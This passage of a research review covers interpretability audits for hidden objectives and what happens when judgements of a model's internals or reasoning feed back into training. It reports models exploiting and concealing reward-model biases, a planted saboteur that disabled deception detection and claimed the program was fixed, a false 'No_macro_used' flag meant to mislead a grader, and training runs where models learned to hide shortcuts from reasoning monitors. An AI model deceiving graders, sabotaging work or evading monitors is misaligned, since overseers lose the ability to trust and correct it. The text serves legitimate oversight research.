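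Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The flaw they planted was a motive. Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second network that has learned to score answers roughly as people would. Marks and colleagues trained their model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe two stages of training:

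- The model first learned from invented documents about a fake University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor.
- Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

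The other five biases appeared only in the documents. If the model acted on those as well, that would suggest it had learned the general aim and not just 47 separate habits.

Auditors can notice the habits fairly easily, since the model may put chocolate in an omelette recipe. To win the game, they have to discover that the model has learned about the biases and is exploiting them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that played found the hidden objective.

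This shows that people can uncover a planted motive, but it is weaker evidence that they can read one from a model's representations. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in earlier versions of the game depended heavily on access to the training data. The data contain the answer in plain English, so an auditor who thinks to search them for "reward model" has nearly found the motive.

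### Replaying the game with AI auditors

People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. That makes it hard to measure how much any one tool helps, so in 2025 Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start fresh each time. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden goal 13 per cent of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

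Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning, but the two overlapped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one trained on data that left out the invented documents. The first autoencoder may have helped largely by leading the agents to documents that revealed the flaw. In a real audit, such documents might be extremely rare or not exist.

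Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 to separate the two contributions, using a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder (the method that describes activations in English), both trained on general data without the documents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game. In a typical successful run, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and read descriptions of the activations behind the answer, some of which referred to the chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases.

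Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the success rates for auditors that had no training data to search. The benefit of the descriptions depended on how much of the data the auditor could see:

| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding descriptions of activations |
|---|---|
| None | Success rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% |
| Only the first stage, which included the invented documents | No benefit, because searching worked well without them |
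| Both stages | Success rose |

The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any of these conditions. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

Auditors that could search only the data from the first stage of training did better than auditors that could search everything. Those with access to everything mostly searched the data from later training, apparently because they expected the flaw to come from there. Those with only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

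The result without training data is the most direct evidence so far that descriptions of activations can lead an auditor to a hidden motive. But the researchers read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research on the same model had already found a feature for reward-model bias. A real auditor wouldn't have that research. When the researchers used a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. They had trained the autoencoders for their other evaluations at that later layer, so someone who followed their usual practice would have missed the motive.

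The autoencoder started as a copy of the flawed model, so it had also learned from the invented documents. Some descriptions may come from the verbalizer's training on those documents instead of from the activation. This doesn't matter much to an auditor, who can start from a copy of any model under review, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence about what was in the activations. The effect of the layer still suggests that the activations matter.

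Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also added a clause to the scoring rules, because they thought the earlier rules gave too little credit to auditors who established the motive from the model's internals. This is reasonable, but together with the change of auditor it means that the 12 to 15 per cent can't be compared with the 13 per cent from 2025.

Auditors with descriptions did not find significantly more of the model's faulty behaviours than auditors without them. The descriptions mainly helped them connect odd behaviour they had already seen to the reason for it. A reviewer could therefore learn that a model exploits its graders without learning that it avoids telling people to see a doctor.

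### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Results from one flawed model may not apply to others, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a public language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The researchers made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and two ways of training the model not to confess, one more effective than the other.

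The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the model and sometimes had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Three of the extra tools used another language model to write many varied prompts:

| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Varied fragments of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
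| Varied opening words that the model's answers must start with | 51.6% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools involves looking inside the model. The five that do raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they made the auditor 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than conversation alone. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points. This is discouraging because overseers most need to look inside a model when it conceals its flaws well.

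Part of the problem was that the auditor could not make good use of what the tools found. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a strong clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles. Pushing activations towards honesty made models confess to misconduct they hadn't committed, so the auditor wasted time on false leads.

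In other cases the clues were enough. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. On one version of the model, the auditor identified this scepticism in one of 16 runs with conversation alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations. But two of the tools that write varied prompts led to success in 15 runs.

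Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between finding clues and using them to narrow as auditors become more capable, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model. They also cite a game in which flawed models deliberately underperformed on tests, and auditors without access to the models' internals failed to identify them. So prompting may not have an advantage for every kind of flaw.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

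Planted flaws might be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its representations. A fault that emerges from ordinary training could be spread more widely.

*Would this change your answer?* tests predictions about altered prompts, using behaviours that nobody planted. In one example, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the researchers changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy.

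Like natural language autoencoders, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders did not help Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effects of such changes better than it could from the conversation alone. The researchers got the same result with predictors from two other companies. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving each tool's instructions and settings did not help either. The tools improved some predictions but made others worse.

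The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but they explicitly connected the two for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that made a difference. A reviewer who suspects that a phrase matters can remove it and run the model again. The researchers had an AI agent do this automatically, running five to 15 experiments for each behaviour at a cost of about $1 to $2.

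Reading activations should be more useful when reviewers don't know what to change. Anthropic had such a problem while reviewing Claude Opus 4.6.

### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. It still did so when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka", which had seemed a likely trigger, with "champagne". Descriptions of the activations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker writing in English.

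They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to a foreign language, a different one each time. The descriptions mentioned the right language well before the reply began and rarely mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer is unlikely to have been inventing the references.

The model seemed to be inferring the user's native language from very faint clues. The researchers suspected that some of its training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. A model trained on such examples could better predict the responses by inferring the prompt's original language. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

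In this case reviewers understood why the model had learned a representation, as well as what it represented and how the model used it. The model represented the user's supposed native language and used it to choose the language of the reply, which fit the faulty training examples but was a bad way to answer real users. The descriptions showed only what the model represented and when, and people worked out what kind of training data could have caused it. Finding the faulty examples strongly supports their explanation, though retraining the model without those examples would have been a more direct test.

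Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), a public account of the tests Anthropic ran before release, covers language switching, among other behaviours. It concludes that none of the issues Anthropic identified reached a concerning level.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also investigated cases in which the model kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, although its written calculations repeatedly came to 24. They had suspected that it had memorised a problem with the wrong answer. The descriptions again helped them trace the behaviour to the training data.

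### A correct answer and a misleading report

In another test of Claude Opus 4.6, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

A reader of the conversation can't tell why the model did this. It might have trusted its own arithmetic, failed to notice the tool's answer or set out to deceive the user. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then returned to that answer. They mentioned deception and something incorrect, but only when the model wrote its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive anyone.

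They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was processing the original problem, and they contributed more to its answer than a feature for the tool's number, which ended in 92. This confirms that the model had calculated the answer in advance and relied on that calculation more than on the tool.

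The graph is weaker evidence that the model did not intend to deceive. That conclusion rests on the earlier descriptions not mentioning deception, and descriptions often omit things, as they did when the model suspected blackmail tests. The reviewers could be fairly confident about how the model arrived at 491, but less confident about why it didn't mention 492. This issue did not prevent the release either.

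### The "No_macro_used" flag

A third case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and set a variable at the top of its script to "No_macro_used=True".

Anyone who reads the script can see that the statement is false, but it could be a careless mistake. According to the descriptions, the model internally represented a grader and treated the flag as a way to mislead the grader, though the model wrote nothing about this.

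The evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence for the explanation of the Russian replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed it up with a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, in the experiment that offered a reward for even numbers, but that didn't test whether Mythos Preview wrote the flag to deceive a grader. Researchers could test this by repeating the task with a clear statement that a person would read every line, and checking whether the flag disappeared.

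Anthropic made the case public and described it as cheating in its summary of the research. Even an unconfirmed description like this gives a developer good reason to check how the task is graded.

### How developers use this evidence

The formal decision on Claude Opus 4.6 mostly concerned what the model could do. Specialist teams assessed whether it could help people make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or do AI research on its own, and another team criticised their reports. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy then chose the level of safeguards. The tests for AI research could no longer clearly rule out the next level, so the judgement about AI research was based mainly on qualitative impressions of the model and a survey of employees.

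Anthropic used interpretability in a separate assessment of whether the model was likely to misbehave. It describes activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools for investigating particular behaviours. It also made some tests more informative by pushing the model's activations away from a direction associated with being tested, so that reviewers could see how the model behaved when it was less likely to treat the situation as a test. This method requires finding a direction that has the intended effect, but not understanding everything the model represents.

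Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how networks work by breaking them into readable parts. Over the past year, it has moved towards research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in writing, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

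One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what models do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

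Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. Both teams now put more effort into answering specific questions about a model than into the understanding someone would need to approve its representations as a whole. Neither change means that complete understanding is impossible.

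### Finding a fault and approving the whole

An auditor in an auditing game knows that there is a flaw and can stop after finding it. The people reviewing Claude Opus 4.6 had a strange reply to explain, so they knew which conversation to examine and roughly what to look for. An overseer who wants to approve everything a model represents has no such starting point, and would also have to examine representations that have never caused a strange reply, including ones that matter only in untested situations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

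Using these tools for a review before release would take too much computing and staff time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every activation in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, and a review can involve thousands of transcripts. Reading a large dictionary of features would take people more than a thousand working years. Even with unlimited resources, reviewers could still choose the wrong layer or miss a fault that a description mentions only indirectly.

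### What it means when an audit finds nothing

Anthropic has cited its audits before release as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether those audits would detect a model that did sabotage it. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two models that had no such training. When one saboteur had to repair a program that monitored AI systems for deception, it switched off the detection and reported that the program was fixed.

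An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for each of five models. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly and was more than 97 per cent confident about each saboteur. The audit examined what the models did and wrote, not their activations.

The automated auditor's reports and scores exposed only one of the three models. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these got lost when it summarised thousands of transcripts. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

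The audit caught all three saboteurs, which is good evidence that it would catch one that doesn't hide its aims. Three successes are too few to establish a precise rate, though, because an audit that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in 20. Treutlein and colleagues also did not train their saboteurs to conceal their aims or to behave well when they detected signs of a test.

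A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a practical problem for audits of behaviour. In a test of destructive coding, Anthropic found signs of this suspicion in descriptions of Claude's activations for 16 per cent of transcripts, although Claude never expressed it in writing. The figure was 26 per cent for a popular set of programming problems and less than 1 per cent for real conversations.

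The value of a clean audit depends on how often the audit would have caught the flaw. Let q be the probability of a flaw before the audit, and p the probability that the audit catches a flaw if there is one. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then:

probability of a flaw after a clean audit = q(1 − p) / (q(1 − p) + 1 − q)

Suppose that q is 10 per cent, which is an invented figure. Using success rates from the audits of planted flaws for p gives:

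| Chance of catching a flaw (p) | Source of the rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | One AI auditor in the 2025 game | 8.8% |
| 42% | Many AI auditors in the same game | 6.1% |
| 58% | The best tool in AuditBench | 4.5% |
| 95% | Invented, for comparison | 0.6% |

These rates are only rough guides to real reviews. The first two include only audits that identified the hidden goal, whereas a reviewer can delay a release on much weaker grounds. For the third, an audit was successful if any of ten guesses was right, but a reviewer of a real model would not know which guess to believe. Real reviews also combine many tests and involve experienced people. But real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, and a capable model might hide them better.

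Repeating an audit reduces the remaining risk only if the new audit could catch what the first one missed. If ten audits all examine activations from a layer that doesn't reveal the flaw, all ten can miss it. An overseer learns more from a second audit that uses a different layer, searches the training data or tests the model in situations it is less likely to recognise as a test.

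## Training runs in which a judgement of the internals is fed back

Auditors judge a finished model, so training can't adapt it to what they like. In Christiano's proposal, people's scores would shape the representation during training, so the model could adapt to what the scorers like. That makes both problems with his proposal more serious: the cost of human judgements and the need for people to understand what they are scoring. Researchers have tried several partial versions of the idea, with people, formulas or language models as the judge.

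### Choosing among models by how quickly people can use them

An early attempt relied on a stopwatch. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, looked for the model M that makes this product as large as possible:

p(X | M) × p(M)

The first term is high if M fits the data X well, and the second is high if people can quickly work out what M will predict. Barnes's scheme for identifying dog breeds makes a similar trade-off, except that people there judge how plausible the knowledge is.

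The models were decision trees, which are flow charts of simple questions. Some predicted whether a mushroom was edible, and others whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Lage and colleagues trained 500 trees for each task and set a minimum accuracy. A small group of machine learning researchers then answered eight questions about one tree, and software used their average response time to choose the next tree. Testing ten trees took about 560 answers from seven people for the income task and 720 from nine people for the mushroom task.

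People answered faster as the search went on. Practice probably explains little of this, since someone who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster. But with so few participants, none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers had first tried online workers, whose times varied so much that a full run would have cost about $1,000 without giving a clear signal.

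Speed is also a poor substitute for judging a rationale, because a bad one such as "if the lower half is mostly white, it is a husky" would do very well on this test. For neural networks, Lage and colleagues proposed showing people a small decision tree that approximates the network's answers near one input. People would then be judging the tree, and the network could represent its input in any way. The researchers tested this version only in simulations, without people.

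### Removing what people judge irrelevant

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked for a judgement much closer to the one Christiano had in mind. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender.

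The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features, then estimated how much the classifier's error would rise if they set each feature to zero. This left a circuit of 67 features. For each one, they read the texts that activated it most strongly and checked which words the language model became more or less likely to write without it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to a person's profession, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero.

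They tested the result on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so a classifier that ignored gender would score about 50 per cent.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
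| After removal and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With 67 judgements, people made the classifier almost as good as one trained on data without the flaw. A program that used gender labels to pick 55 features to remove achieved the same overall accuracy, but only 62.9 per cent for the worst group.

The researchers had to decide what each feature responded to and whether that was a good reason to call someone a nurse. They could do this because everyone knows roughly what nurses and professors do. They also needed features they could interpret, and gave up on a version that used single neurons because they could make sense of almost none of the neurons.

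Marks and colleagues point out that their method doesn't require anyone to know the unwanted clue in advance. But they judged the features themselves, and people who have built a dataset around gender will quickly notice features for it. The autoencoders also missed 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, and nobody could inspect that part.

### When a removed concept comes back

The further training in that experiment used the same one-sided biographies, yet the classifier did not go back to relying on gender. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, had less success with photographs of birds. In their training data, water birds mostly appeared in front of water and land birds in front of land. Six people looked through the concepts each model had learned and marked the ones that seemed irrelevant, such as "beach".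 The researchers then removed these concepts and tried two kinds of retraining.

They used two types of model. Post-hoc CBM has roughly 10 to 30 concepts described in words, and PIP-Net has 100 to 200 concepts that people see as patches of photographs. The table gives each model's accuracy on the combination of subject and background it handled worst. MetaShift is another collection of photographs with misleading clues.

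| Model and photographs | Original | Concepts removed | Ordinary retraining | Targeted retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Removal alone made Post-hoc CBM worse on both sets of photographs. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that a model with so few concepts had relied on the background instead of the birds, so removal left it with little information to use. Deleting a concept can do harm even when the overseer is right that the concept is irrelevant.

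Models relied on the background again after ordinary retraining. In one model, "forest" and "tree" had been among the five most important concepts for land birds. After those two were removed and the model was retrained, "bamboo" entered the top five. The background still helped the model classify the photographs, and other concepts could provide information about it. The remaining concepts can also carry traces of the removed ones through leakage. Marks and colleagues may have avoided this problem because they removed most of the circuit, which perhaps left the model few other ways to use gender.

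The targeted method changes what the data reward. It scores every training photograph for the unwanted concepts, then makes a second dataset by shuffling the bird labels, which breaks the link between bird and background. A classifier learns to estimate the probability η that a given combination of label and concept scores came from the shuffled set. Each photograph then receives a weight:

u = η / (1 − η)

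Suppose η is 0.2 for a water bird on a beach and 0.8 for a water bird on grass. Their weights are 0.25 and 4, so the photograph on grass counts 16 times as much in training. The method also mixes images of unwanted concepts into the photographs with low weights. People's judgements about a short list of concepts thus correct thousands of examples. The results for Post-hoc CBM varied between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points on the birds, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

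A language model could also do the judging. When one marked the concepts in Post-hoc CBM, targeted retraining raised worst-group accuracy on birds to 58.3 per cent, while removing them without retraining cut it to 2.5 per cent.

### Penalising features throughout training

Developers can also suppress a feature throughout training. Concept ablation fine-tuning (2025) deletes unwanted directions from a language model's activations throughout fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) instead uses a penalty to try to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as giving wrong financial advice, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

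Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared a normal model with a misaligned one and listed the sparse autoencoder features that had changed most. They kept a feature if strengthening the change in the normal model caused bad behaviour and reversing it in the misaligned model reduced bad behaviour. This tests how the model uses a feature, so they chose the features without having to know what any of them stood for.

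They then fine-tuned the normal model with an extra term in its training target:

total error = ordinary error + λ × Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's activation in the model during training, z₀ is its activation in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If z₀ is 0.2, the feature adds 0.09 to the sum when z rises to 0.5 and nothing when z falls to 0.1. For features that misalignment weakens, z and z₀ swap places.

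The penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93 per cent, averaged over six kinds of training data. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models were about 4 per cent worse at the narrow task. But the misalignment came back when fine-tuning went on for much longer. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that it then depended on other features or layers, which the penalty did not cover.

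This is a real example of the danger of using an overseer's judgement as a training signal. The penalised features could stay where the overseer wanted them while the behaviour they once controlled returned, so someone who watched only those features would have thought the penalty was still working.

### Training a network to keep content readable

An overseer might do better to reward readable content than to punish unwanted content. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* tries this with a method called RECAP. During training, simple classifiers called probes try to read chosen facts from the network's activations, and the network learns to make them succeed:

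total error = language-modelling error + w × probe error

The largest test used Pythia-160M, and the facts were whether particular words had appeared in the recent text. Dingeto then trained new probes that had played no part in the network's training. With 64 chosen words, these probes ranked a passage containing a word above one without it 97 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 77 to 80 per cent for probes on an ordinary network.

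Language-modelling error rose by 0.010 nats, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An increase of that size would mean giving the correct next word about 1 per cent less probability on average. With 512 words the increase was 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or 13 to 18 per cent less probability. Keeping a few facts readable may barely affect a network's predictions, but keeping many readable makes the predictions worse when the network has limited room.

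The fresh probes also revealed a failure that the training score had hidden. In one run with 512 words, the probes used in training reached a low error by always predicting that a word was absent, which was usually true, but a fresh probe could extract no additional information from the network. Giving equal weight to present and absent words fixed this.

Dingeto also tried a more direct approach, training a network to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions. This destroyed readable content without making the network worse at predicting words. A representation can match a simple explanation better by containing less, so training that rewards easy explanation may remove details an overseer needs.

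Readable content makes written explanations easier to check. Dingeto replaced true words in descriptions of activations with false ones, choosing the replacements that harmed the reconstruction score least. A probe on the RECAP network still ranked true words above false ones 95 per cent of the time, while a probe on the ordinary network did no better than chance. The advantage disappeared for words outside the chosen set.

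Keeping the gain also requires continued training with the probes, because the content became harder to read within a few hundred steps once training continued without them. And RECAP shows only what a network stores. Changing the activations barely affected the network's behaviour, so the network could store the chosen facts in readable form and compute its answers from something else. A concept bottleneck model at least has to compute every answer from its concepts.

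### A penalty on written reasoning

The clearest warning about feeding a judgement back into training comes from the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. This reasoning is a fair stand-in for an internal representation, because the model reads it as it continues, and it is often informative. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that a leading model commonly spelled out plans to subvert its task in its written reasoning, and that a second language model was very effective at spotting them.

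Google then saw what happens when training acts on such text. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of training:

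- words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning
- signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26 per cent more frequent
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent

If we treat the 26 per cent as a rise in the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because Google measured these things in different ways. But the problem had grown, and an overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half.

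In a similar run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which ordinary rewards for high scores could explain. Google cites the result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

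Similarly, when OpenAI's researchers trained a model against a monitor of its reasoning, it learned to hide its cheating instead of becoming honest, according to Dingeto. Misleading reasoning can appear even when training doesn't penalise its content. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model produced models that cheated while writing as if they were solving the problem, perhaps because honest-looking text was closer to what the original model would have written.

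Results from penalising what a model writes may exaggerate how easily a network can hide things in its activations. A model can leave a plan out of its writing, but any plan it uses has to be somewhere in its activations. However, there are far more places for a plan in the activations than in the text, and people can't read any of them directly. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. Cheng reports that Google's models are better at this than OpenAI's, so the same penalty might have a different effect on another model.

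### When approval rewards concealment

An example with invented numbers shows when a penalty backfires. Suppose a model scores 0.6 on average if it does a task properly and 1 if it takes a shortcut. An overseer subtracts 0.8 whenever they notice a shortcut. They always notice a shortcut that is mentioned in the model's output, and they notice an unmentioned one with probability d.

| What the model does | No penalty | Penalty, d = 10% | Penalty, d = 60% |
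|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task properly | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Takes a shortcut silently | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.52 |

Without a penalty, the model has a reason to take shortcuts but no reason to hide them. Once shortcuts are penalised, silent ones earn the highest reward if the overseer is poor at catching them. If the overseer catches a fraction d of silent shortcuts, they earn 1 − 0.8d on average, while doing the task properly earns 0.6. Doing the task properly therefore earns the most only if d is above 0.5. In general, d has to exceed the gain from the shortcut divided by the penalty.

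A larger penalty lowers that threshold. With a penalty of 4, catching a tenth of silent shortcuts would be enough to cancel the gain. But the model would receive the same penalty when falsely accused, and it would learn to avoid anything that resembles a shortcut.

Even in the last column, a silent shortcut scores better than one the model mentions. This matters early in training, when the model may not yet be able to do the task. If doing it properly earned only 0.1, the silent shortcut would score highest, and training would reinforce it before the model could get better at the honest method.

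The same calculation applies to internal features if "mentions it" is replaced with "represents it where the overseer looks". This can happen without any model intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores well, and a network scores well when its unwanted computation is somewhere the overseer doesn't look.

### Approving one step at a time

Training reinforces some bad behaviour only because a later reward makes up for an odd earlier step. MONA, a method Lindner describes in Filan's AXRP interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, removes that incentive. It rewards each step for its immediate result and for how sensible an overseer thinks it is in the long run, but not for any reward that later steps receive.

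In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received one score for writing correct tests and another for writing a program that passed them. Ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests, such as one checking that an empty list gives 0, and a program that always returned 0.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that thorough tests score 0.8 and lead to a program that scores 0.6, while trivial tests score 0.7 and lead to a program that scores 1. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so trivial tests earn more reward, 1.7 against 1.4. MONA rewards the tests on their own score, so thorough tests earn more, 0.8 against 0.7. The overseer only has to rate the trivial tests slightly lower and doesn't have to know what they are for.

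Filan objected that a judge who checked only correctness would score trivial and thorough tests the same. Lindner agreed that MONA would then not push the model away from trivial tests, though it would not push it towards them either. The judge in the experiment was a language model meant to check correctness, but it probably also gave higher scores to more thorough tests. MONA's success therefore depended partly on the judge being able to recognise good tests to some degree.

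The model sometimes cheated within a single step by writing a program that listed the right output for each test. The researchers prevented this with a separate penalty on long programs. Lindner thinks cheating within one step is easier to catch because the model has fewer ways to mislead people. But MONA would not have prevented the unstated shortcuts in Google's run if the shortcut and the reasoning that left it out belonged to the same step.

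Filan also raised an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo that to approve the first paragraph of a book, an overseer has to imagine how the book will continue. If they imagine it wrongly, their approval can reward a long-term plan they would have rejected, even though no later reward reaches the first step. Similarly, to approve a representation, the overseer must foresee how the network will use it, so they still need to understand its use and rationale.

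### Judging once and judging throughout

A single judgement is safer than a continuous one because it leaves less opportunity to exploit mistakes. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a hidden fault that makes it look excellent. If people choose the best-looking of 500 models, as Lage and colleagues did with their trees, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that the 500 include one with the fault. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the weights in whatever direction improves the score, so it will move towards the fault if the score rises along the way.

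Removing features and then training further falls between these two cases. After Marks and colleagues set 55 features to zero, nothing in the later training rewarded the classifier for looking acceptable. The data could still reward it for detecting gender through other features, just as the bird classifiers' data rewarded them for detecting the background. An overseer can check for this by inspecting the model again, which is a fair test because training never used the new inspection.

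This suggests keeping some judges out of training. Dingeto cites Bailey and colleagues (2024), who showed that optimisation can disguise activations from monitors that read them. Dingeto also cites Wehner and Fritz (2025), who fine-tuned a model using the original probes and found that retrained probes could detect the target again, so the network had moved the information without erasing it. New probes are needed even when the model isn't being trained to evade the old ones, since Dingeto found that ordinary training made old probes almost useless within 1,500 steps.

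A check held in reserve loses its value if developers keep retraining the model until it passes. Suppose every version has a hidden flaw, and the check has a 10 per cent chance of missing it in each version, independently of the others. If developers test ten versions, the chance that at least one passes is 65 per cent.
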